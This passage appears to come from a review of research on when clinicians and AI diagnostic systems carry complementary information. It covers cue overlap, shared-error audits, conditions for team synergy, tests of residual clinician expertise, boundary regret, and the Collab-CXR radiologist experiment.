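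A cue that only the AI uses may still add little. When Makino and colleagues retrained the AI systems on blurred images, blurring no longer made them worse at distinguishing malignant soft-tissue lesions from other cases. The fine detail may have contained little useful information that the coarser features lacked.

### Whether overlap changes as AI improves

*A Bayesian Framework* argues that overlap, the share of an AI system's cues that the clinician also has, stays roughly constant as the system gets better. Suppose the system could draw on 1,000 cues, and the clinician has 600 of them. If it picks up cues at random, an early version with 100 cues will share about 60 with the clinician, and a later version with 500 will share about 300. Overlap is about 60% both times, so it depends on the medical field rather than on the quality of the AI.

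How much a more accurate AI helps the clinician depends largely on whether its extra cues are random. In the earlier example, with an overlap of 0.5, raising the AI's precision from 1 to 1.5 raises its remaining precision from 0.29 to 0.46 if overlap stays constant. But if the clinician already has all the extra cues, overlap rises to two thirds and the remaining precision falls to 0.25, making the more accurate AI slightly less useful to her.

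Real systems do not pick up cues at random. For example, a system trained to reproduce radiologists' reports would tend to learn the features that radiologists already mention. *A Bayesian Framework* recommends training AI to predict what people miss, which would reduce the overlap. Its result is better read as a baseline for cases where nobody steers the AI towards or away from what clinicians know.

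The paper states two exceptions. Overlap can change if clinicians start paying attention to different things or if the AI gains access to new kinds of data. New data could raise or lower overlap. If the system in the example gained 500 cues from the clinical history, all known to the clinician, she would have 1,100 of its 1,500 possible cues, and overlap would rise from 60% to 73%. Genetic data that she had never seen would lower overlap.

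A clinician's opinion can become part of a language model's evidence. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested 21 model configurations on 61 published cases. The models listed at least three of the same possible diagnoses as an expert clinician in 65.8% of runs when they hadn't seen the expert's reasoning. This rose to 93.5% when they saw it first, even though they were instructed to do their own analysis. Their lists also included the correct diagnosis more often, but partly because they repeated it from the expert's list. If a model has seen a clinician's opinion, its agreement is therefore not independent confirmation.

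### Accuracy, disagreement and noise

A source can be highly accurate without adding complementary information. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) point out in *Complementary Vulnerabilities* that two models with the same 90% accuracy can differ greatly in how much they help clinicians, because one may miss the same cases the clinicians miss while the other gets those cases right.

In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) built two AI systems for an experiment on predicting house prices. Their average errors were almost the same, 14.3% and 14.5%, but only one system used two features that the 421 participants couldn't interpret. Used perfectly, that system would have reduced error by 4.6 percentage points beyond the best use of the participants' own guesses, compared with 2.0 points for the other.

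The actual improvements over the participants' unaided guesses were much closer, at 6.2 and 6.0 points, probably because either system could also correct simpler mistakes. The improvements differed more, at 6.9 and 5.3 points, when the display highlighted which features supplied the complementary information. So the measure ranked the two systems correctly, but most of the potential advantage appeared only when people could see those features highlighted. Guo and colleagues also applied their measure to chest X-rays, where AI models and radiologists' reports each contained information that the other lacked.

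Frequent disagreement is no better than accuracy as a guide to whether two sources are complementary. Suppose a clinician is right in 90% of cases, and an AI system copies her answers but reverses one in ten at random. In 1,000 cases, they disagree on 100. The AI is right in ten of those, which is a tenth of her errors, and she is right in the other 90. Because she can't tell which ten the AI gets right, she does best to ignore it every time, so its marginal value is zero.

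The AI in this example makes different errors from the clinician, but only because of noise. Noise in the clinician's readings is different, because removing it makes her readings more accurate. If she misreads a film because she is tired, a second reading by an AI system, a colleague or herself the next morning will often correct the error. That is a good reason to get a second reading, but it does not show that the AI has evidence about the patient that she lacks.

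One way to separate the two explanations is to check whether an AI system helps more than another clinician would. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) combined physicians' diagnoses of 2,133 written cases with those of five language models that are now several generations old. The physicians and models received the same text, so no model had extra facts about the patient. Even so, adding one of the two best models to a group of physicians improved the group's diagnoses more than adding another physician did. When a model failed to list the correct diagnosis, an individual physician listed it 30% to 38% of the time.

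Zöller and colleagues attribute the gain to physicians and models making different kinds of errors. Models agreed with each other more than with physicians, especially when both were wrong, which suggests that the two groups interpret the same facts differently. But four of the five models were also more accurate than the average physician, so higher accuracy could explain part of their advantage over an extra physician.

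Amoei and colleagues propose that hospitals check for shared errors before they adopt an AI system. Clinicians and the AI diagnose the same cases separately, and the hospital counts how often both are wrong. In their worked example, the clinician errs in 9.5% of cases and the AI in 7.5%. If the errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases, but in the example both are wrong in 1.5%, about twice as many. With the noisy copy, both would be wrong in 9% of cases, five times the 1.8% expected if the errors were independent.

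The check needs a great many cases. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a system if shared errors occur at more than 1.2 times the rate expected if errors were independent. A pair whose errors were independent would pass convincingly in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000.

Shared errors are also hard to interpret, because some cases are difficult for everyone. In *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026), five AI systems diagnosed 150 primary care cases. All five got the leading diagnosis wrong in eight cases, and in seven of those every physician who answered was wrong too. The AI systems and the physicians may have made the same mistake, or the case descriptions may have lacked the facts needed for a diagnosis. If facts were missing, improving the diagnosis would require collecting more information, since no combination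 of the existing opinions would help.

### When a team outperforms both its members

Complementary information makes complementary performance possible, but someone still has to decide which party to follow when they disagree. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* sets out conditions for success, using "synergy" for complementary performance. The simplest version assumes Agreement: if the clinician and the AI give the same answer, the team keeps it. The team then outperforms both members if, and only if, two further conditions hold:

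- Human Correction: when the final decision follows the clinician against the AI, the clinician is right more often than not.
- Algorithmic Correction: when the final decision follows the AI against the clinician, the AI is right more often than not.

The proof counts the cases where the clinician overrules the AI, because under Agreement these are the only cases where the team's answer differs from the AI's. Relative to the AI, each correct overruling adds one to the team's number of correct answers, and each mistaken one subtracts one. The same reasoning applies to the comparison with the clinician.

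Clinicians sometimes abandon an answer even after the AI has confirmed it. The two correction conditions still guarantee success if at least half of these reversals are right. If most are wrong, the team can still succeed, but good overrulings must outnumber bad ones by more than the net loss from the reversals. This must hold both for overrulings of the AI and for overrulings of the clinician.

These conditions show where a team fails, but not why. They depend on the final decisions, so nobody can check them until clinicians have used the system. The paper applies them to its seven clinical case studies, in which clinicians answered before and after seeing the AI's diagnosis. The last two columns in the table count the cases in which clinicians were right to overrule the AI and the cases in which they were wrong to.

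| Task | Clinician accuracy | AI accuracy | Team accuracy | Clinician and AI disagreed | Correct overrulings | Wrong overrulings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee lesions, MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 33% | 202 | 238 |
| Heart rhythms, ECG | 59% | 70% | 66% | 30% | 71 | 102 |
| Bleeding, colonoscopy video | 73% | 83% | 78% | 29% | 410 | 649 |
| Inflammatory lesions, capsule endoscopy | 78% | 81% | 80% | 21% | 336 | 350 |
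| Spinal fractures, X-ray | 79% | 78% | 88% | 34% | 45 | 9 |
| Ulcerative colitis, endoscopy | 83% | 80% | 84% | 27% | 494 | 345 |
| Colorectal lesions, endoscopy video | 77% | 73% | 80% | 24% | 954 | 251 |

The team outperformed both members in the last three studies, the only ones in which the clinicians were more accurate than the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues found the same pattern in an earlier meta-analysis. Algorithmic Correction held in all seven studies, but Human Correction failed in the first four. The rate of disagreement did not distinguish the teams that succeeded from those that failed. It was 33% for knee lesions and 34% for spinal fractures.

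Clinicians in the four studies seem to have given the AI too little weight, which is called automation neglect. They rejected correct AI advice 1,339 times and gave up a correct answer for wrong advice only 169 times. When clinicians and the AI disagreed, the AI was right in 56% to 68% of cases, depending on the study, but the clinicians kept their own answer in 68% to 87%. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* attributes the four failures to a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages clinicians from correcting it, but these counts do not fit that explanation well.

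In the two most successful studies, the clinicians were good at telling good advice from bad. When clinicians in the spinal X-ray study disagreed with the AI, they kept their own answer in 90% of the cases where they were right and 19% of the cases where they were wrong. For colorectal lesions, the figures were 64% and 23%. For knee lesions, they were 91% and 84%, so the clinicians kept their answers almost regardless of whether they were right.

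The spinal study's nine-point gain comes from only 12 X-rays and may not hold up in a larger study. Only the spinal and colorectal studies used real AI systems. The other five used simulated ones, whose mistakes may lack the visual clues that would help a clinician recognise a real system's error.

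## Testing whether clinicians know something the AI does not

A hospital that is considering letting an AI system decide alone needs to know beforehand whether its doctors have anything to add.

Comparing the accuracy of clinicians and an AI does not show whether the clinicians know something the AI does not. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) explains why with a simple model in which the severity of an illness is the sum of two parts, one captured in the patient's records and one visible only at the bedside. An algorithm measures the recorded part precisely. A doctor notices only whether each part is high or low, and also makes random errors. The algorithm can be much more accurate than the doctor, yet the doctor's judgement still contains information that no algorithm could get from the records.

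### Comparing patients who look alike

To test whether doctors use information the algorithm lacks, Alur and colleagues look at patients the algorithm can't distinguish. If two patients have the same value for every input, an algorithm that uses only those inputs must give them the same score. If doctors can still tell which of the two will do badly, they must be using other information.

Let X be the algorithm's inputs, Ŷ the doctor's decision and Y the outcome. The hypothesis under test is that Ŷ and Y are independent among patients with the same X, meaning that the doctor adds nothing. The test has four steps:

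1. Pair patients whose inputs are identical, or as similar as possible.
2. Count the doctors' errors across all the pairs.
3. Toss a coin for each pair. On heads, swap the two patients' decisions but leave their outcomes alone. Then count the errors again.
4. Repeat the third step many times, and calculate how often the shuffled decisions produce as few errors as the real ones.

If the doctors know nothing beyond the AI's inputs, swapping their decisions between patients should not increase errors on average. If almost every shuffle produces more errors than the doctors' real decisions, the doctors probably have extra information.

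Most pairs don't affect the result, because a swap changes the number of errors only when the two patients differ in both decision and outcome. If both patients went home, or both did well, the number of errors stays the same.

### Bleeding patients in the emergency department

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three hospitals with gastrointestinal bleeding between 2014 and 2018. Emergency doctors decided whether to admit each patient. The algorithm was the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which estimates risk from nine inputs, including blood pressure, pulse, haemoglobin and whether the patient has fainted. Guidelines suggest that patients who score 0 or 1 can safely go home.

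The researchers counted an admission as justified if the patient had urgent treatment to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days. They counted a discharge as a mistake if the patient died or had to be readmitted within 30 days. About 42% of patients had one of these bad outcomes.

| Decision rule | Patients admitted | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' own decisions | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
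| Admit if the score is above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Admit if the score is above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The score looks at least as good as the doctors on these figures. Using it with the guideline cutoff would have led to fewer admissions and hardly any more missed bad outcomes.

The test nevertheless found strong evidence that the doctors used information missing from the score. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs to the score, 44 differed in both the decision and the outcome. In 42 of those, the doctors had admitted the patient who did badly and sent the other one home, and in two they had done the reverse. If the doctors had no extra information, a result this lopsided would be as unlikely as getting at most two tails in 44 coin tosses, which is less than a one in ten billion chance.

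The test can't identify the extra information. Alur and colleagues suggest blood thinners as one possibility, since they make severe bleeding more likely and the score doesn't include them. A doctor can ask the patient about them, but the answer could also be an input to a better algorithm, so the result shows only that these nine inputs leave something out.

The result may also be partly an artefact, because the doctor's decision can affect the recorded outcome. An admitted patient counts as a bad outcome if a specialist treats the bleeding, but a discharged patient counts only if they die or come back. Some patients who recovered at home might have received the same treatment, and so counted as bad outcomes, if they had been admitted. Alur and colleagues argue that this problem is limited, because a gastrointestinal specialist usually makes the treatment decision and the records show readmissions.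 Their argument is reasonable, but this effect could still account for some of the 42-to-2 margin.

A hospital would also want to know which patients benefit from a doctor's judgement. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) tried to find out in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, using 2,893 of the same patients. These patients fell into 669 groups with identical inputs within each group, and most groups had only a handful of members. The full sample was large enough to show that doctors add information on average, but the groups were too small to show for which patients.

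Grouping patients by their total score gives larger groups. Within most of these groups, including those just above and below the usual cutoff, the doctors' decisions still predicted who would do badly. This is weaker evidence, though, because patients with the same total can have different inputs, and a better algorithm might use those differences. As a compromise, the researchers grouped patients whom no decision tree with up to three levels of questions could usefully separate. This gave seven groups, and the doctors' judgement still added information.

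### When no two patients are identical

Two X-rays never match pixel for pixel, so the original test does not work on images. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, therefore use a broader definition of looking alike. They choose a class of algorithms and call a group of patients S indistinguishable if, for every algorithm f in the class:

|Cov(f(X), Y | X in S)| ≤ α

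Here α is a small number, and Cov is the covariance, which is zero when the algorithm's output has no linear relationship with the outcome. In such a group, none of the algorithms is much use for telling sick patients from healthy ones. A doctor's judgement can still improve the predictions if it covaries with the outcome there. Alur and colleagues prove that, in that group, a linear formula based on the doctor's judgement would have a squared error lower than any of the algorithms' by at least 4 × Cov(Y, Ŷ)² − 2α, where Y is the outcome and Ŷ is the doctor's judgement.

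The test used eight AI models from a public competition and 500 chest X-rays. The task was to detect atelectasis, a partial or complete collapse of a lung. Five radiologists voted on each X-ray to set the diagnostic standard, and three others were the readers being tested. Overall, the three readers and the AI models performed about equally well.

All eight models said that atelectasis was present in the same 148 patients, or 29.6% of the total. The published percentages imply that 106 of them had it and 42 did not. The radiologists disagreed with the models about some of these patients:

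| Reader | Correctly ruled out, of 42 without atelectasis | Wrongly ruled out, of 106 with atelectasis |
|---|---|---|
| All eight AI models | 0 | 0 |
| Radiologist 1 | 18 | 17 |
| Radiologist 2 | 20 | 29 |
| Radiologist 3 | 8 | 7 |

The radiologists' opinions were informative, because each radiologist ruled out atelectasis more often in patients who did not have it than in patients who did. Radiologist 1 ruled it out in 43% of patients without it and 16% of patients with it. Alur and colleagues conclude that the radiologists outperformed the AI models in this group, but they use a correlation measure that gives a score of zero to any reader who always says "present". Radiologists 1 and 3 each classified one more patient correctly than the models did, and Radiologist 2 classified nine fewer correctly.

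These readers saw only the X-ray, so they can't have been using the clinical history. Alur and colleagues consider the result a lower bound on what radiologists could add in practice, when they know more about the patient. But the result may also overstate what the readers added. The radiologists who set the standard looked at the same images, so any habit that radiologists share would count as knowledge. The comparison also used the models' yes-or-no answers, and the underlying probabilities might have distinguished between some of the 148 patients.

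The results were similar for two of the other four conditions the researchers studied. The remaining two had too few cases to tell.

### Measuring how much each party adds

The tests above can show that doctors have extra information, but not how much it is worth. Guo and colleagues estimate its worth by comparing the best payoffs achievable with and without it. Their measure is an estimate of the marginal value v(A|H), except that the clinician's recorded decisions stand in for everything the clinician knows. If D is the clinician's decision, V is a new signal such as an AI prediction, and R is the best achievable average payoff, then:

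value of V given D = R(D and V) − R(D)

To calculate the value of the new signal, V, they fit one statistical model that predicts the outcome from D alone and another that predicts it from D and V. For each case, they choose the best action under each model's predicted probability and calculate its payoff given the true outcome. The value of V is the average difference in payoff between the two models' actions. Swapping the roles of the clinician and the AI gives the value of the clinician's judgement to someone who already has the AI prediction.

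Suppose radiologists report a finding in 100 patients, and 60 of them turn out to have the disease. Each probability prediction is scored as one minus its squared error. Someone who knows only the reports does best by predicting 60% for everyone, which scores 0.76 on average. Suppose an AI system then splits the 100 patients into two halves, with disease rates of 80% and 40%. Predicting those rates scores 0.80 on average, so the AI adds 0.04 per patient in this group.

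R(D) is the payoff someone could get if they knew how often patients with each kind of report have the disease, not the payoff the radiologists themselves got. If radiologists consistently overestimate a risk, the first statistical model corrects for that before the analysis credits the AI with anything. But the analysis treats anything a radiologist noticed and left out of the report as missing, so it can credit the AI with supplying it.

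Guo and colleagues applied the measure to MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays and radiologists' reports from a Boston hospital. They trained five AI models to predict heart dysfunction from the image and tested them on 12,229 X-rays. They used two blood tests, troponin and NT-proBNP, as the diagnostic standard, which avoids judging radiologists against other radiologists' opinions.

Every AI model contributed information that the reports lacked, worth at least 20% of the total value available from the reports and all five models combined. The reports also added information beyond what each model provided.

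The figure for the AI models probably overestimates how much information they could add for a radiologist. Guo and colleagues used software to reduce each report to a label of positive, negative or uncertain, so some of what a model appeared to add could already have been in the written report. The models had also been trained to predict the blood test result, while the radiologists were describing an image. Some of what the reports added to the models may have come from the clinical history, because radiologists normally read the reason for the request.

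Another difficulty is that the data include only patients who had one of the blood tests. Suppose 1,000 patients have a chest X-ray, and the report mentions an enlarged heart in 100 of them. Doctors test all 100 and find heart dysfunction in 50. Of the other 900, 90 have heart dysfunction, but doctors test only the 100 who have chest pain and find dysfunction in 40.

In this example, an enlarged heart raises the chance of heart dysfunction from 10% to 50% among all patients, but only from 40% to 50% among those tested. Data from the tested patients would therefore greatly understate the value of the report. With a different pattern of testing, the data could overstate it, and the records alone aren't enough to tell which has happened.

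### Which findings carry the extra information

In *COMPLLLM*, Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to identify what radiology reports add to a vision model's predictions. The language model takes a report and a prediction, and lists the findings in the report that should change the prediction.

The training starts with a list of findings that appear in the reports. A regression estimates how each finding changes the probability of heart dysfunction, given the vision model's prediction. For each patient, the researchers select the smallest set of findings in the report that improves the prediction as much as possible, and train the language model to produce that set. A final round of training rewards the language model for useful findings, but only if they are in the report.

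The researchers first checked the method on artificial data with a known answer. They generated outcomes from a set of findings and hid two of them, pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) and oedema (fluid in the lung), from the simulated AI prediction. The language model recovered both but also listed 14 other kinds of finding, so it was better at identifying relevant findings than at excluding irrelevant ones.

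On real patients, the vision model alone was right about heart dysfunction in 81.9% of cases. Twelve findings from the reports raised this to 83.9%, or 20 more correct predictions per 1,000 patients:

| Finding in the report | Gain in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| No pneumothorax (air around the lung) | 0.48 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.40 |
| No pleural effusion | 0.32 |
| Pulmonary congestion | 0.24 |
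| Enlarged outline of the heart | 0.16 |
| Seven other findings combined | 0.34 |

Radiologists can see all twelve findings on the X-ray itself, so the extra information in the reports seems to have come mostly from a better reading of the same image rather than from symptoms or past records. Three of the twelve are different ways of saying that the heart looks large, so there are fewer than twelve distinct findings.

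The finding with the largest gain is hard to explain medically. Guo and colleagues discussed six cases with a cardiologist and an internist, who found most of the selected findings sensible. But when one case listed the absence of both pleural effusion and pneumothorax, the two doctors considered the pneumothorax part largely irrelevant to heart dysfunction. Perhaps radiologists mention the absence of pneumothorax more often for certain patients, such as those who have just had a tube inserted. The phrase would then help predict the outcome without being evidence about the heart.

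In another case, the cardiologist noticed a history of heart problems that the language model had not listed. The method discards findings too rare to estimate reliably, so it may lose important parts of the clinical history. It could also extract history that makes the task too easy. In the artificial test, it extracted the finding "positive troponins", so some reports apparently mention a blood test that defines the real outcome. That finding is not among the twelve, however, so it probably does not explain the gain.

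### Information that does not change the decision

In *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) argue that tests like Alur and colleagues' measure the wrong thing, because a clinician's opinion can make a prediction more accurate without changing what anyone should do.

They propose measuring boundary regret, the expected loss from sticking with the action that looked best before the clinician gave an opinion. Let a be the best action given the AI prediction alone, and let b be the probability of disease after also hearing the clinician. Then:

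boundary regret = best expected payoff at b − expected payoff of action a at b

A clinician's opinion about a patient has zero value by this measure unless it moves the probability across the decision threshold. Shah and colleagues prove that the average of this value over everything the clinician might say equals the value of consulting the clinician about that patient.

Suppose an AI system estimates that a patient has a 40% chance of disease, and a radiologist is about to read the film. The radiologist has a 40% chance of saying "present", which would raise the probability of disease to 70%, and a 60% chance of saying "absent", which would lower it to 20%. The doctor can either treat the patient or not.

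If both kinds of error are equally bad, the threshold for treating is one half. Let a correct decision score 1 and a wrong one score 0. Based on the AI prediction alone, the doctor should not treat. If the radiologist says "present", treating scores 0.7 on average and not treating scores 0.3, so keeping the original plan loses 0.4. If the radiologist says "absent", the original plan is still best, so keeping it loses nothing. The radiologist says "present" in 40% of these cases, so the average boundary regret is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16.

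| Threshold | Best action on the AI prediction alone | If the radiologist says "present" (70%) | If the radiologist says "absent" (20%) | Average boundary regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | Don't treat | Treat | Don't treat | 0.16 |
| 1/6 | Treat | Treat | Treat | 0 |
| 5/6 | Don't treat | Don't treat | Don't treat | 0 |

The radiologist is equally well informed in all three rows, but the reading is worth something only in the first.

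The objection applies to the 148 patients whom all eight AI models classified as having atelectasis. Their average chance of having it was 72%. That chance fell to 49% when Radiologist 1 ruled it out, 59% when Radiologist 2 did, and 47% when Radiologist 3 did. With a decision threshold of one half, Radiologists 1 and 3 would only just change the decision, and Radiologist 2 never would. With a threshold of one third, which Agarwal and colleagues inferred for the median radiologist, none of the three would ever change it, even though their opinions contained real information about these patients.

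### How often prediction and decision value diverge

Shah and colleagues tested the argument on the same 500 chest X-rays with a different AI model. They studied 25 reader-task pairs, matching each of five radiologists with each of five conditions. For every X-ray in the evaluation, they estimated how much the radiologist's opinion improved the prediction and how much boundary regret it produced. They measured improvement as the change in the log of the probability given to the correct answer. On average, the radiologist's opinion multiplied that probability by about 1.5.

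They then calculated, within each pair, the correlation between predictive gain and boundary regret:

| Threshold | Average correlation | Pairs with any boundary regret | Share of strongest disagreements with no boundary regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | +0.48 | 25 of 25 | 11% |
| 1/6 | −0.05 | 25 of 25 | 28% |
| 5/6 | −0.11 | 7 of 25 | 97% |

The last column covers the 10% of cases in which the radiologist and the AI disagreed most. With a threshold of 5/6, even these disagreements almost never changed the best action, because few of the probabilities were close to 5/6.

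That threshold, which Shah and colleagues included as an extreme case, implies that a false alarm is five times as bad as a miss. The median radiologist's threshold of 1/3 lies between the other two in the table, and every pair had some decision value at those two. The near-zero correlation at 1/6 means that predictive gain was a poor guide to which patients would benefit from the radiologists' opinions, not that the opinions were useless there.

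The result at 1/6 also depends on the AI model. When Shah and colleagues repeated the analysis with six versions of the model and eight radiologists, the average correlation at that threshold was +0.20. The results at 1/2 and 5/6 held up better, with average correlations of +0.47 and −0.06.

As in Alur and colleagues' X-ray study, the diagnostic standard came from other radiologists. Shah and colleagues compared each reader with the majority vote of the other four, so no reader's own diagnosis counted toward the standard. This removes the most obvious source of bias, but mistakes that most radiologists share could still inflate both the predictive gain and the boundary regret.

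Guo and colleagues' measure can avoid Shah and colleagues' objection, because the user chooses the payoff. If a hospital sets the payoff to match its actual decision, information that never changes the best action has a value of zero. The main MIMIC-CXR result instead uses squared error, which counts any improvement in the probability, even one that changes no decision. Guo and colleagues also compared the five AI models at thresholds across the whole range, and the same model added the most to the reports at every threshold. This helps a hospital choose between the models, but it does not show that the best one would change many decisions at the hospital's own threshold.

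### Why real teams may gain less

Both measures describe what an ideal decision-maker could achieve, and both rely on estimated probabilities. In one simulation, Shah and colleagues made the AI's odds of disease too high or too low by a factor of about 2.7. The human's opinion then appeared to have decision value in about half of the cases where it actually had none. A hospital that wants to use boundary regret to choose cases for human review would first need to check that the probabilities are well calibrated.

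Even if the estimates are right, people may not use the information. Guo and colleagues analysed an experiment in which 5,524 people judged whether videos were deepfakes. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the information value available from all sources, and people's unaided judgements contained about 15%. After people saw the AI's predictions, their judgements contained about 30%, less than half of what they would have had if they had copied the AI.

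Pointing out relevant evidence may help people make more accurate judgments. In the ComplLLM study, 232 online participants judged whether a chatbot's replies were toxic, using another group's ratings as a guide. They were right 49.8% of the time with the ratings alone, and 60.9% of the time when they also saw a language model's explanation of what the ratings had missed. Giving them a more accurate AI's verdict did not help (48.2%). The researchers did not run the same experiment with clinicians.

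## What AI predictions and clinical history each add: experiments with radiologists

Audits of past decisions can show that radiologists and an AI system each have information the other lacks, but finding out what radiologists would do with both takes an experiment that controls what they see. In the largest known experiment of this kind, Agarwal and colleagues had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 patients, with or without an AI system's predictions and with or without the clinical history. The data are public under the name Collab-CXR, and Moehring, Kutwal and colleagues (2025) describe them in *A Dataset for Understanding Radiologist-Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*.

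### How the experiment worked

Each radiologist worked under four conditions: X-ray only, X-ray with AI, X-ray with history, and X-ray with both. The history consisted of the referring doctor's notes, the vital signs and any laboratory results available when the doctor ordered the X-ray. It contained no earlier X-rays, because the researchers chose patients who had none. The AI system, CheXpert, did not mark the location of its findings on the image.

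The radiologists used a slider to show how likely they thought each finding was, and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main results cover two broad findings, airspace opacity (the pale patch in the earlier pneumonia example) and cardiomediastinal abnormality (something unusual about the heart or the centre of the chest).

Radiologists differ so much in skill that comparing a group with AI to a group without it would have required a very large number of them. Agarwal and colleagues instead had each radiologist work with and without AI, using three designs:

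| Design | Radiologists | Patients per radiologist | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 159 | 60 | A different set of 15 patients in each condition |
| 2 | 33 | 60 | Every patient in all four conditions, over four sessions at least two weeks apart |
| 3 | 35 | 50 | Every patient first without AI, then with it; history for half of the patients |

The designs have different weaknesses. In Design 1 no patient appears twice, so memory can't affect the results, but researchers can't compare how the same radiologist reads the same film with different information. Design 2 allows that comparison, but a radiologist might remember an AI prediction from an earlier session. The two-week gaps seem to have prevented this, because radiologists' estimates moved towards a prediction on the screen but not towards one they had seen in a previous session. In Design 3 the AI prediction always comes last, so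 it can't influence the unaided reading, but any improvement could come partly from reading the film a second time.

Most participants worked for teleradiology companies, which read scans remotely for hospitals. Those in Design 2 were staff radiologists at a Vietnamese hospital group. Everyone first looked at 50 example X-rays with the AI's predictions and had to pass a short test, which included a question about whether the AI used the clinical history. In Designs 1 and 3, some randomly chosen radiologists could earn a $120 bonus for accurate estimates, but the bonus did not measurably change accuracy.

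The main score is the deviation from the diagnostic standard, and lower scores are better. It measures the distance between the probability a radiologist gives a finding and the yes-or-no verdict of the five-expert panel. If the panel counts a finding as present and the radiologist puts its probability at 70%, the deviation is 0.30.

### Average effects

The table shows the averages for the four conditions, calculated from Agarwal and colleagues' regression estimates. The times exclude Design 3.

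| Condition | Deviation from the panel | Deviation from the AI prediction | Seconds per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray only | 0.226 | 0.212 | 154 |
| X-ray and AI | 0.229 | 0.172 | 160 |
| X-ray and history | 0.217 | 0.211 | 162 |
| X-ray, AI and history | 0.221 | 0.173 | 167 |

History reduced the deviation from the panel by 4.0%, a small gain, and most of the earlier reader studies also found that history helped. AI had no significant effect on the average deviation, and the estimate is precise enough to make an improvement of more than about 2% unlikely. Readings took about 4% longer with AI.

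When the radiologists could see the AI's predictions, their estimates were 18.3% closer to those predictions but, on average, no closer to the panel's answer. Most would have done better to copy the AI, because its AUC of 0.85 was higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. The statistical combination of both sources had an AUC of 0.88, higher than that of 86% of the radiologists.

History might also have made the AI more useful, for instance by helping radiologists recognise its mistakes. Having both would then have reduced the deviation by more than the sum of their separate effects. The estimated interaction was 0.001, statistically indistinguishable from zero, but its standard error was 0.005, so the experiment could have missed an interaction as large as the whole benefit of history.

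### Gains and losses behind the zero average

AI did change how accurately radiologists diagnosed individual patients. When the predicted probability of a finding was below 20%, seeing the prediction brought radiologists' assessments closer to the panel's. When the prediction was near the middle of the range, seeing it made them less accurate. Predictions between 60% and 80% seemed to improve accuracy again, but there were too few such cases to be sure.

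A made-up example shows how these effects can cancel. Suppose the AI confidently rules out a finding in 60 of 100 cases, and seeing its prediction reduces the deviation by 0.02 in each. In the other 40 cases the AI is uncertain, and seeing its prediction increases the deviation by 0.03. The reductions and increases each total 1.2, so the average effect is zero even though the AI affected every case.

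The losses came partly from false alarms. When the AI prediction was between 20% and 60%, radiologists gave higher probabilities on average than they did without it. Suppose a radiologist would have put the chance of an opacity at 10% but, after seeing an AI prediction of 40%, puts it at 25%. If the panel found no opacity, as it did on most films, the deviation rises from 0.10 to 0.25.

An estimate of 25% still means that the opacity is probably absent, so a higher deviation doesn't necessarily lead to a worse decision. But radiologists also made more mistakes about whether to recommend treatment or follow-up when the AI was uncertain. Patel reanalyzed 40,285 of these recommendations in *Impact of AI Assistance on Radiologist Follow-up Recommendations in Chest Radiography* and found that radiologists were more likely to recommend treatment or follow-up with the AI than with only the history.

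Agarwal and colleagues also sorted the cases by how confident the radiologist had been without AI. Assistance helped radiologists who had been unsure and harmed those who had been confident that a finding was absent. This is weaker evidence because rereading a film could produce some of the same pattern. A radiologist who first gave a probability of 2% can go much higher on the next reading but only slightly lower. Sorting by the AI prediction avoids this problem, since the prediction is the same at every reading.

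A radiologist who combined the two sources correctly would give an uncertain prediction little weight, so the losses suggest that radiologists combine the evidence incorrectly. Agarwal and colleagues try to identify the mistake with a model of how radiologists update their beliefs.

### How much depends on the diagnostic standard

Because the five experts also had the clinical history, it may look more useful than it is. Agarwal and colleagues rescored the experiment in several ways to see whether the results held. The table shows the change in deviation when radiologists had only the history or only the AI in addition to the X-ray, so negative numbers are improvements:

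| Diagnostic standard | Change with history | Change with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Panel's yes-or-no verdict (main analysis) | −0.009 | +0.003 |
| Panel's verdict, clear cases only | −0.004 | +0.007 |
| Panel's verdict, with "present" meaning above 30% instead of 50% | −0.011 | −0.001 |
| Panel's average probability | −0.007 | −0.006 |
| Other participants who had the history | −0.014 | +0.008 |
| Other participants who saw only the X-ray | +0.003 | +0.019 |

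The standard errors are all 0.003 or 0.004, so the smallest changes could easily be due to chance.

The last two rows provide the best test of the objection, because both standards come from participants in the experiment and differ in whether those participants had the history. History seemed to reduce the deviation by 0.014 when the standard came from participants who had the history, but this benefit disappeared when the standard came from participants who did not.

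Both standards are biased. If history leads a radiologist to a correct diagnosis that the film alone would not support, a standard based only on films will probably count that diagnosis as a mistake. The true benefit of history is probably somewhere between the two estimates. Measuring it precisely would require an outcome that does not depend on anyone's reading of the X-ray.

History also helped less when the analysis excluded cases where the panel's average was too close to 50% to be clear. This result fits either explanation, because unclear films are where history can help most and also where the panel is most likely to have relied on it.

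The effect of AI also depends on how the estimates are scored. When the standard was the panel's average probability instead of its yes-or-no verdict, AI improved radiologists' estimates almost as much as clinical history did, although the gain was borderline statistically significant. For example, if the panel's average for an opacity is 30% and a radiologist moves from 10% to 20% after seeing the AI prediction, the new estimate is closer to the panel's average but further from its verdict of "absent". The finding that AI gives no average gain is therefore less certain than the other checks suggest, though none of these analyses shows a large gain.

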